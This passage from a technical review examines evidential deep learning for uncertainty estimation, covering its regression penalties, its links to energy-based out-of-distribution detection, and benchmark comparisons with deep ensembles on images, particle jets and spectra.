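Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same cubic curve, each with 1,000 points between −4 and 4, noise with a standard deviation of 3, and λ = 0.01. As Amini and colleagues had found, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the training range. But the estimated standard deviation of the noise peaked at about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, and α was about 2. These values imply that ν was about 0.03 and that, in the middle of the training data, roughly 97% of the variance counted as epistemic.

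The networks had moved towards ν = 0, but at different speeds for different inputs. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. This push weakens as the errors shrink, so the final value of ν mostly reflects the errors in the first few passes through the data. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method uses the speed of learning as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and that only relative differences in the score are meaningful.

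The redundancy between β and ν even helps, because it slows the fall of ν. When the researchers added a similar penalty to an ordinary loss without this redundancy, ν dropped to zero within machine precision, even for very small λ. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports another training problem, in which the gradient shrinks to zero for inputs with very high uncertainty and the network stops learning from them. The paper adds a penalty that addresses this.

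Meinert and colleagues proposed using the width of the Student-t distribution as aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as epistemic uncertainty. They also divided the error in the penalty by the width, so that noisy regions don't automatically lose evidence. They tested this on a flat signal with one narrow pulse, where the noise was ten times larger to the right of the pulse than to the left. Epistemic uncertainty was lopsided around the pulse with the original penalty and became symmetric with the modified loss, although results varied between runs.

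The new definitions worked less well for estimating depth from photographs of rooms, the main practical test in the 2019 paper. $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ was less helpful than the original epistemic score, which was almost the same as the width, as follows from the formulas when ν is small. An ordinary network that outputs only a mean and a standard deviation showed similar behaviour. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training steps. After 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from unfamiliar outdoor ones. Much of the original success on this task may therefore come from the total predicted uncertainty, which doesn't require a second-order distribution.

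In a later depth-estimation test, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) found that evidential confidence scores only partly separated accurate from inaccurate predictions. The paper proposes a competing method, and its other baselines also did poorly.

Meinert and colleagues call evidential regression a heuristic and admit that they cannot repair its underlying flaw. They still consider it useful when the only response to high uncertainty is to reject the prediction and ask a human, because the exact uncertainty value then matters less.

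### Measuring the noise separately

*PEEL* (Wang, 2026) adds the missing information by measuring the noise in computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image of the inside of a body from X-ray measurements. Wang trains a network using only the Student-t loss, which determines γ, α and $c$, and freezes it. A simulator then produces 32 scans of each training object, each with fresh noise. An additional output learns to predict, from a single scan, the variance of the network's reconstructions across these 32 scans.

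This gives the aleatoric variance directly, and subtracting it from the total gives the epistemic variance, so no penalty or λ is necessary. In the example with a total variance of 2, a measured noise variance of 0.5 would imply β = 0.5, ν = 1/3 and an epistemic variance of 1.5.

On 30 new simulated objects at five radiation doses, the rank correlation between predicted noise variances and those from 400 repeated scans was between 0.83 and 0.95. The predicted noise was smaller than the total variance in about 99% of pixels, which the subtraction requires. But Wang ran the experiment only once, on objects similar to the training objects, and had no correct values to check the epistemic part against.

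PEEL's epistemic variance is also hard to interpret because it need not vanish with unlimited training data. The total variance describes how far the reconstruction is from the true image. Subtracting the variation due to noise leaves the epistemic part, which is, on average, the squared systematic error. For example, the network might blur a small lesion in every scan because the measurements contain too little information to locate its edges. More training objects would not remove that error.

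### Choosing a split by rule

Other recent methods make the four outputs unique without measuring anything new. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) multiplies the error by a KL divergence from a fairly flat target distribution. The target copies the network's γ and ν to avoid the problem with zero evidence, and the designer chooses the target's remaining parameter, $\beta_r$, for the task. The divergence then depends only on α and β. For a given fit, the divergence is smallest at $\beta = \alpha\beta_r$, so $\beta_r$ largely determines how much variance counts as noise.

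*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and requires 2α = $r$ν, usually with $r = 1$. The tail shape then determines ν. If the noise itself follows a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with α = 2, the network sets ν = 4 and attributes a fifth of the variance to ignorance, even with unlimited data.

*ELECTRIC* (2026), another CT method, calls directly predicted parameters "operational evidential quantities". It also offers a version based on the Bayesian update for $n$ observations, which adds $n$ to ν and $n/2$ to α and so links them in a similar way. If the network outputs $n$, however, $n$ is still a learned number rather than a count of observations.

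The table applies these rules to the earlier example, with α = 2, $c = 2$ and λ too small to noticeably affect the fit.

| Rule | ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on 2ν + α | towards 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Entropy over mean and variance | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Constraint 2α = ν | 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, $\beta_r = 0.25$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| KL penalty, $\beta_r = 1$ | towards infinity | 2 | 0 |

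### A test in particle physics

Bahl and colleagues compared the original penalty with the constraint 2α = ν on a problem where they knew the correct values. Their networks approximated a slow calculation of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given outcome. Both versions had an average relative error of about 0.003%. In both, the epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than the other part of the variance, and often much smaller than the actual errors.

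This is the opposite of what the penalty's exact optimum would give, probably because the training values contained no noise. The errors became tiny, so the penalty had almost no effect on ν.

When the researchers added noise to the training values in a narrow range of collision energies, the penalized version performed "significantly worse", and they continued with only the constrained version. That version recovered noise levels of 1% and 10% well, but blurred the edges of the noisy range when the noise was 0.1%. They also report that evidential regression, ensembles and Bayesian networks all identified a gap in the training data.

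## Why do evidential scores often detect unfamiliar inputs all the same?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires a score that is usually higher for them than for familiar ones. Evidential scores can do this even if they do not measure missing knowledge. Shen and colleagues explain the success of evidential networks by comparing them to energy-based detectors, whose designers do not claim to measure knowledge. The mathematical resemblance is close, but it doesn't fully explain why a network outputs little evidence for images unlike those in its training set.

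### Ranking inputs or measuring ignorance

An engineer can use vacuity to rank inputs from familiar to strange, so that a person checks the strangest ones first. The engineer can also read it as an amount of ignorance, so that a vacuity of 0.9 means that the network has almost no evidence about the input. The AUROC tests only the ranking, as these three imaginary networks show:

| Network | Vacuity, familiar inputs | Vacuity, unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Inputs above an alarm threshold of 0.5 |
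|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | Unfamiliar ones only |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 1 | None |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | All |

All three are perfect detectors, but network B's vacuity implies near-certainty about a combine harvester it has never seen.

A method can also improve uncertainty values without improving their ranking. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling, which adjusts an ordinary classifier's confidence with a single number, was no better than the unadjusted classifier at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely.

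### The energy of an ordinary classifier

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that engineers can compute from any trained classifier. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the network's outputs before the softmax, the energy of an input is

$$E = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Adding 5 to every output leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so the energy keeps information about the overall size of the outputs that the softmax discards. In one published example, a CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

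Some evidential networks compute their Dirichlet parameters as $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. For these networks,

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} = e^{-E}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S} = K e^{E}$$

The logarithm of the total concentration $S$ equals the negative energy, so vacuity and energy rank inputs identically. For networks that compute their parameters differently, Shen and colleagues define the energy as $-\ln S$, which preserves this relationship.

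Ordinary training determines neither the energy nor the total concentration. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that the ordinary loss can approach zero whether the total concentration stays finite or goes to infinity.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training images, and that low energy corresponds to a high density of such images. Training plausibly tends to lower the energy, because a training step that changed only the outputs would do so whenever the network already ranked the correct class first. The link between energy and density is doubtful, because the loss does not favor energies that match density. Adding a constant to all of an image's outputs, with a different constant for each image, would change the energies arbitrarily but leave the loss the same.

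### The two training objectives

To control the energy directly, Liu and colleagues also proposed a training objective that uses unfamiliar examples from outside the task. With $\hat p_y$ for the probability of the correct class and $w$ for a weight, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln \hat p_y + w\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2\big]$$

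The network incurs a penalty if a familiar input's energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ or an outside example's energy is below the higher limit $m_{\text{out}}$. The corresponding objective for the 2019 prior network, with $y$ for the vector that has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+y/\lambda)\big]\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]\Big]$$

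| Purpose | Energy training | Evidential training |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the classes | Ordinary classification loss | Proportions of the target Dirichlet parameters |
| Mark familiar inputs | Energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ | Total concentration near K + 1/λ |
| Mark outside examples | Energy above $m_{\text{out}}$ | Total concentration near K |

Shen and colleagues match the two objectives by setting $m_{\text{in}} = -\ln(1/\lambda)$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -\ln K$. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, these limits are −9.2 and −2.3. The designer chooses both sets of targets, so neither set depends on how much information the training data provide about an input.

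Energy training stops penalising a familiar input once its energy is low enough, while evidential training also penalises a total concentration that is too high. At the optimum of the evidential objective, all familiar inputs have the same total concentration and therefore the same energy. This may help detection, because unfamiliar inputs are easier to spot when the familiar ones have similar scores.

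Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet mathematics matters for detection by replacing the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target parameters. Detection was similar for all four methods they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the high target for familiar inputs matters more than the theory used to justify it.

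The replacement loss has a different optimum for ambiguous inputs. For a smudge that is equally often a tank or a truck, with three classes and λ = 0.0001, the optimal total concentration is 10,003 with the KL divergence but only 201 with the replacement. Detection results barely changed with the replacement, perhaps because the test photographs are rarely ambiguous. Such tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a score separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

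### When training includes no unfamiliar examples

On their paper's poster, Shen and colleagues attribute evidential networks' success at detection to the resemblance to energy-based detectors. This explanation is convincing for prior networks, because their training explicitly lowers the total concentration on outside examples. But most evidential methods, including Belief Matching and the 2018 method, use no outside examples, so their losses leave the evidence for unfamiliar inputs unconstrained.

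The network's structure then determines how much evidence such inputs receive, and the amount is sometimes wrong. Shen and colleagues trained a small Belief Matching network on points from three two-dimensional clusters, and its epistemic uncertainty did not distinguish the clusters from the empty regions around them. A ReLU network is linear in each region of its input space, so its outputs can keep growing far from the data. For example, if the evidence for "tank" is five times some measurement that is about 2 for real tanks, an object that measures 20 gets about ten times as much evidence as a real tank.

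The same method worked much better on photographs. When trained on CIFAR-10, Belief Matching detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.975, using mutual information as the score. One plausible explanation is that training makes evidence depend on visual features that recur in the training images, and unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of them. The other results fit this explanation. The AUROC was 0.988 for heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images but 0.874 for TinyImageNet, whose everyday photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10. However, this is a tendency of image networks, and the loss does not guarantee it.

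Detection is also less reliable on harder tasks. When Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead, Belief Matching's AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.715. The 2018 method scored 0.687 on house numbers and 0.505 on distorted CIFAR-100 images, barely better than guessing.

Detection fails completely if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. A classifier for tanks, trucks and cars needs only features that distinguish those three classes, such as tracks and a long protruding tube. A tracked harvester with its unloading pipe extended could have nearly the same features as a tank. The final layer would then output nearly the same evidence for both, whatever the value of λ.

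Shen and colleagues observed this problem, known as feature collapse, in a posterior network that reduced each CIFAR-10 image to two numbers. Its density estimate correctly assigned high uncertainty to empty regions of this two-dimensional space. But the network placed unfamiliar images in the same regions as CIFAR-10 images, so the unfamiliar ones received low uncertainty. Shen and colleagues compressed the images this severely to make the problem visible in a plot, and larger feature spaces may suffer less from it.

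### Detection improves as λ shrinks

If the score measured missing knowledge, changing λ without changing the training data should not make the score much more informative. Shen and colleagues tested this by training four evidential methods on CIFAR-10 with λ set to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, then measuring the average AUROC for detecting house numbers, clothing images, TinyImageNet photographs and distorted CIFAR-10 images.

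Detection generally improved as λ became smaller. Shen and colleagues write in their text that this always happens, but in the caption to their plot they write only that it "generally" does.

One possible reason is the size of the training targets. With ten classes, a total concentration of 10 means no evidence. The target for familiar images is 20 when λ = 0.1, only twice that value, but 10,010 when λ = 0.0001, about a thousand times that value. With the higher target, an unfamiliar image that receives moderate evidence can differ more in score from a familiar one. A large λ also pulls the class probabilities closer together, which may make useful features harder to learn.

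Whichever reason is right, the network with λ = 0.0001 was trained on no more images than the one with λ = 0.1. It detects unfamiliar inputs better, but its total concentration implies thousands of observations per image. Choosing λ for the best detection therefore makes the score less believable as a measure of knowledge.

The experiment tested λ only down to 0.0001 and used only CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, so it does not show that everyone should make λ as small as possible. An engineer who picks λ by its detection results also needs some unfamiliar images to test on, and the best setting for those may not be the best for the objects that appear in use.

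### Training on unfamiliar examples

Adding outside examples to the training data, a seemingly obvious way to control evidence for unfamiliar inputs, did not work well in Shen and colleagues' main comparison. They trained the 2019 prior network on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 photographs as outside examples. Its AUROC averaged 0.76 over the four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.94 for Belief Matching, which used no outside examples.

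Shen and colleagues traced much of the problem to the network's architecture. They tested two common image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from each batch of images. Removing batch normalisation improved detection. They suggest that such architectural differences explain why other researchers had failed to reproduce the prior network's original results.

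The training procedure may also have contributed. The losses fluctuated because the familiar and outside examples had conflicting effects on the network. The researchers therefore kept the version with the best classification accuracy, which was not necessarily the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Liu and colleagues had much more success with outside examples. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for ten more passes with their energy objective, using a large, varied collection of small images as outside examples. Its average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.919 to 0.989. Because the two experiments used similar training objectives, the difference in their results suggests that the choice of outside examples and the training procedure matter a great deal, although the networks and test sets also differed.

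### Scores that cost nothing extra

An ordinary classifier's highest class probability and energy can already be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, so an evidential network should outperform both scores to justify its special training. Shen and colleagues' comparison of detection methods does not test this because all nine methods are evidential.

Liu and colleagues show that scores from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier can detect unfamiliar images well. Across six unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC was 0.909 for the highest class probability and 0.919 for the energy. The difference was much larger when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The highest class probability then let through 51% of unfamiliar images, compared with 33% for the energy. But the energy had a slightly lower AUROC than the highest class probability on house numbers, and one 0.03 lower on textures.

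*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the highest class probability, energy and the largest single output before the softmax on three network designs. With the same kind of threshold, the highest class probability worked best for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3 and the largest output for Swin Transformer. An evidential paper that compares its method with only one of these scores could therefore make the method look better than it is.

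Chun and colleagues directly compared ordinary and evidential losses by using each to continue training already trained networks on a small dataset. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, where a perfect score is 100. Random guessing scores the percentage of familiar inputs in the test, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary loss, highest probability | Evidential loss, highest probability | Evidential loss, mutual information |
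|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 73.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, misleading photographs | 92.5 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 64.2 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, artistic renditions | 73.1 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| School reading questions, other exam subjects | 96.0 | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Elementary science questions, other exam subjects | 89.8 | 79.9 | 70.2 |

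The evidential loss helped on CIFAR-10, but most of the gain did not require the second-order distribution. On CIFAR-100, mutual information was 5.5 points better than the ordinary network's highest probability, but the evidential network's own highest probability was already 4.7 points better. The gain on house numbers was smaller than the variation between runs. On the two sets of multiple-choice questions given to the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the evidential scores were clearly worse.

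These numbers may understate how well evidential training works, because the networks adapted to the new loss on only a small dataset. On ImageNet, the additional training also reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 46% with the ordinary loss and 33% with the evidential loss.

Chun and colleagues' own evidential method avoids this damage by leaving the original network unchanged and learning only how much to scale its outputs for each input. With the highest class probability as the score, the method outperformed both kinds of additional training in every comparison. On all three ImageNet tests, that score also detected unfamiliar inputs better than the method's mutual information, which is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty. On sketches, for example, the results were 74.9 and 68.0.

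Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where they counted slightly corrupted images as unfamiliar. For methods that predict a second-order distribution, the best detection score often did not measure disagreement within that distribution. They also warn against relying on CIFAR-10, because the ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of their thirteen tasks.

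### The score as a useful heuristic

Meinert and colleagues defend evidential regression as a heuristic, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* extends this defence to evidential learning in general. On this view, the score is a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty even though the loss does not determine the right spread. The click-model paper proves that its own objective can also reach its maximum when the distribution collapses to a point, and suggests that the proxy's usefulness could explain why evidential learning remains popular. Shen and colleagues partly agree, accepting evidential networks as efficient tools for specific tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

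The defence also matches common practice. Jürgens and colleagues observe that most papers use the scores to rank inputs for tasks such as detection, without interpreting the values further.

However, under this defence only the ranking of the scores is meaningful, so an engineer cannot compare vacuities from two networks or use them to decide whether the training set is large enough. The defence also weakens the claim that evidential networks separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When Mucsányi and colleagues split the uncertainty of twelve methods on ImageNet into these two parts, the rank correlation between the parts was at least 0.78 for every method, including two evidential ones. They estimate that the data account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

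If evidential scores are no longer claimed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, they have to be compared with every other detector on detection performance. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), which introduced Fisher-EDL, compared its method mainly with other Dirichlet-based methods, on the grounds that only these can distinguish different types of uncertainty. A researcher who defends the score as a heuristic cannot use that reason to omit comparisons with an ordinary classifier's highest class probability and energy score.

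## Do ensembles do better when inputs shift or are manipulated?

Deep ensembles usually detect unfamiliar classes better than an evidential network with the 2018 loss. But the difference is sometimes small, and in several comparisons it depends on how well the researchers tuned the evidential network. There is less evidence about blurred or noisy images of familiar classes, and it doesn't clearly favour either approach. Ensembles also have a weakness, because the disagreement among their members does not reliably shrink as the training set grows.

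Much of the reputation of ensembles comes from a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which tested methods on shifted inputs and found that ensembles did best overall. The other methods included temperature scaling, Bayesian approximations and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. The benchmark did not include an evidential network, so it does not directly compare the two approaches.

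### Corrupted images

If fog or blur degrades an image of a tank, the image still shows a tank, and a network may still classify it correctly. An engineer could use an uncertainty score either to detect the degradation or to decide which classifications to trust.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested both uses on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. The methods tested included two evidential ones (the 2018 method and the posterior network), a deep ensemble, and a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share the rest of one network. They started every method from the same kind of pretrained network, searched for good settings for each, and ran the best settings five times. Unequal tuning is therefore less of a problem here than in most comparisons.

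To test detection, they mixed clean photographs with an equal number at the second level of severity. The shallow ensemble did best among the methods that provide a second-order distribution, including both evidential networks. But they scored each method with the best of fourteen formulas. With mutual information, which measures disagreement between the ensemble's output layers, the shallow ensemble did only as well as an ordinary classifier, so its advantage did not come from measuring that disagreement.

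The detector that performed best measured how far an image's features were from those of the training classes. The researchers had prepared it with level-two corruptions, and its lead disappeared when they tested it on level-three corruptions.

For both the evidential networks and the ensembles, accuracy fell from about 78% to below 25% as the corruption became more severe, but the scores still separated right from wrong answers almost as well. Even when AUROC is stable, though, the accepted answers can become less reliable. Suppose a threshold always accepts 75% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a network gets 785 of 1,000 clean images right, the threshold accepts 589 right answers and 43 wrong ones, so 7% of the accepted answers are wrong. If corruption leaves only 250 right answers, the threshold accepts 188 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so 44% of the accepted answers are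 wrong.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the scores themselves also got worse as accuracy fell. Calibration differed between the datasets in a similar way. Under the mildest corruption, the 2018 method and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated on ImageNet, but the shallow ensemble became much worse calibrated on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the variety of ImageNet's photographs may explain the better results there. If so, a network trained on a small collection of sensor images may behave more like the CIFAR-10 networks.

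Both evidential networks were much better than the other methods at flagging their own mistakes on ImageNet, including when the test contained corrupted photographs. Most of the other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary classifier's. But the evidential networks were less accurate, and they lost their advantage when the researchers required the methods to have similar accuracy. A less accurate network may make extra mistakes that are easy to flag, such as those on images where it has little evidence for any class.

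Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, tested whether uncertainty scores could be used to distinguish clean CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted ones. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over 19 kinds of corruption. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted photographs, random guessing would give 50.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
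|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 56.4 | 65.9 | 75.0 |
| 2018 evidential method | 54.8 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| DAEDL, an evidential method that uses feature density | 57.9 | 67.5 | 77.7 |
| Yoon and Kim's evidential method | 59.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |

The 2018 method did worse than an ordinary classifier at every level of corruption, while two later variants did better. All four had trouble with mild corruption. Yoon and Kim did not include an ensemble in this test. An ensemble of ordinary classifiers would probably also beat the 2018 method, but the table doesn't show whether it would beat the newer variants.

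### Jets from unfamiliar particles

Unfamiliar classes are a different problem, because every answer the network can give is wrong. *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by the type of particle that started them.

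The study compared evidential networks trained with the 2018 loss to an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. Each network had about 97,000 parameters, so the ensemble had about 970,000. The study did not test an evidential network of that size, so some of the ensemble's advantage could come from having more parameters.

To create unfamiliar inputs, Khot and colleagues removed some classes from a five-class dataset before training and put them back for testing. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the removed classes, using vacuity for the evidential networks and the variation in members' class probabilities for the ensemble. The λ values are final weights, which the networks reached gradually, as in the 2018 experiments.

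| Removed classes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.380 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.743 | 0.766 |
| W and Z bosons | 0.824 | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.666 | 0.741 |
| All three | 0.386 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.741 |

With the best λ for each test, the evidential network nearly matched the ensemble on top quarks and clearly beat it on W and Z bosons. But with λ = 0, the best setting for W and Z bosons, the network did worse than guessing in the other two tests. Engineers cannot tune λ for objects they do not foresee, so a fairer comparison uses the same λ in all three tests. At λ = 0.1, the ensemble was ahead by 0.065, 0.040 and 0.028.

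The last row may contain an error. The paper prints the same accuracy and AUROC for the ensemble in the second and third tests. The other methods became about two percentage points more accurate when the researchers removed all three classes, so one pair of ensemble figures is probably a copying mistake.

Khot and colleagues attribute the evidential network's difficulty to its inability to distinguish unfamiliar jets from familiar but ambiguous ones. Quark and gluon jets look very similar, and the network assigned high uncertainty to many of them, so unfamiliar jets did not stand out. This is consistent with the exact optimum of the 2018 loss, which gives ambiguous inputs a high vacuity at λ = 1.

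### Flagging mistakes on familiar jets

High uncertainty on hard-to-distinguish jets helps flag mistakes, since networks often misclassify such jets. On a two-class dataset, the ensemble and the best evidential networks were both 93.7% accurate, but the evidential networks were slightly better at flagging their mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.904 compared with 0.890.

With more classes, the evidential networks had a larger lead but lost some accuracy. The table shows results for all five classes of the dataset used in the detection tests. The researchers introduced the penalty in these evidential networks only after 30 passes through the data. The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

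| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for mistakes | Estimated error rate after withholding 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 80.6% | 0.772 | 12.7% |
| Evidential network, λ = 0.1 | 80.1% | 0.814 | 11.7% |
| Evidential network, λ = 0.7 | 77.6% | 0.843 | 12.5% |

The network with λ = 0.7 has the best AUROC by a wide margin, but it makes so many more mistakes that it would only about match the ensemble in selective classification. The network with λ = 0.1 would do slightly better than the ensemble.

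Even this advantage may depend on how Khot and colleagues scored the ensemble. If all ten members give "quark" and "gluon" a probability of one half each, their probabilities do not vary, although half of their answers will be wrong. The entropy of the average prediction would flag such a jet. The choice of score also made a big difference for evidential networks. On a ten-class dataset with λ = 0, vacuity detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.602, compared with 0.816 for the standard deviations of the same Dirichlet distributions and 0.782 for the ensemble's disagreement.

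### Unfamiliar images and stars

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) compared ensembles of ten networks with evidential networks on three image datasets. The study varied the size of the networks and of the training set, which ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the available images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by mutual information, averaged over all combinations of network and training set size.

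| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ensemble of ten | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.883 | 0.819 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.604 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.691 | 0.703 |

The ensemble did clearly better on the first two tests and slightly worse on the third. However, the researchers used λ = 0.01 for every evidential network without tuning it. The averages also include networks trained on only a few hundred images, so they probably underestimate how well either method can do with a full training set.

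Carlotti and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with several evidential methods, including the 2018 method and Re-EDL, a 2025 revision of it. They trained each method four times and report these average AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs:

| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | 2018 method | Re-EDL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
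| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.759 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.752 | 0.910 | 0.963 |
| Light spectra of galaxies and quasars | Spectra of stars | 0.493 | 0.596 | 0.743 |

The 2018 method looks much worse than the ensemble here, but it seems to have trained badly. It reached 91.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with the 99.3% that Sensoy and colleagues reported for a similar network. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 75% and varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. On the spectra, it was no better than guessing between the two familiar classes.

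The comparison with Re-EDL is more informative. Re-EDL was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting Japanese characters but clearly worse on the harder tasks. It was also less accurate on CIFAR-10 (89% versus 96%), so the ensemble may have had better image features as well as a better uncertainty score.

Carlotti and colleagues' own method, which adds an estimate of the training data's density, roughly matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.900 for CIFAR-100 and 0.966 for house numbers. On the spectra, it reached only 0.679. When they removed the classifier from their CIFAR-10 method and kept only the density estimate, detection stayed the same, which supports density estimation more than evidential training.

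The ensemble ranked unfamiliar images well but was still overconfident about them. Carlotti and colleagues measured overconfidence as the sum of squared differences between the ensemble's class probabilities and even ones. With ten classes, this sum is 0 for even probabilities and 0.9 for complete certainty. The ensemble trained on digits averaged 0.61 on Japanese characters. A single prediction would score 0.61 if it gave 84% to one digit and split the rest evenly among the others. The 2018 method averaged only 0.06, but partly because its predictions were so even that they ranked the inputs less well.

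### New environments

A network trained to recognise tanks in forests may later be given images of tanks in a desert, or images from a different infrared camera. The classes are the same, but the background, lighting, contrast and viewing angle may all change together. Adding artificial fog or blur changes far less, because it leaves the original scene in place.

The direct comparisons with ensembles by Mucsányi, Khot, Fellaji, Carlotti and their colleagues use everyday photographs, digits, particle jets and the spectra of distant objects. None uses driving, aerial, radar or infrared images, so they do not test this kind of shift. An ensemble's advantage in detecting CIFAR-100 photographs is weak evidence that it would detect images from a new camera, and even weaker evidence that its uncertainty score would show which answers are still right.

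Mucsányi and colleagues recommend testing at the scale of the intended application before making basic design choices, because their rankings changed so much between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a vehicle, this would mean training both approaches on its sensor data and holding out whole locations, seasons or cameras for testing.

### Does disagreement fall with more data?

Fellaji and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble's uncertainty behaves like a measure of missing knowledge. They required average uncertainty to fall with more training data and to rise with a larger network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

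They derive the first requirement from exact Bayesian learning. Let Θ be the unknown parameters of the network, $D$ the training data, $y$ the label of a test input and $y'$ the label of one additional training example. On average, the extra label reduces the mutual information by

$$I(y;\Theta\mid D) - \mathbb{E}\big[I(y;\Theta\mid D,y')\big] = I(y;y'\mid D) \ge 0$$

The reduction equals how much one label reveals about the other, which cannot be negative. For example, with a flat belief about a coin, the mutual information is 0.193 before any toss and 0.137 after one. The difference of 0.057, up to rounding, is how much one toss reveals about the next.

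The next table shows how often real networks met each requirement when the researchers moved to the next larger training set or compared adjacent network sizes.

| Dataset | More data, lower uncertainty: ensemble | Evidential network | Larger network, higher uncertainty: ensemble | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 92% | 0% | 6% |
| House numbers | 88% | 88% | 17% | 15% |
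| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 92% | 15% | 6% |

Fellaji and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set in steps, and the ensemble's uncertainty fell at fewer than half of them. Exact Bayesian uncertainty would fall on average as data is added, so they conclude that the ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior poorly.

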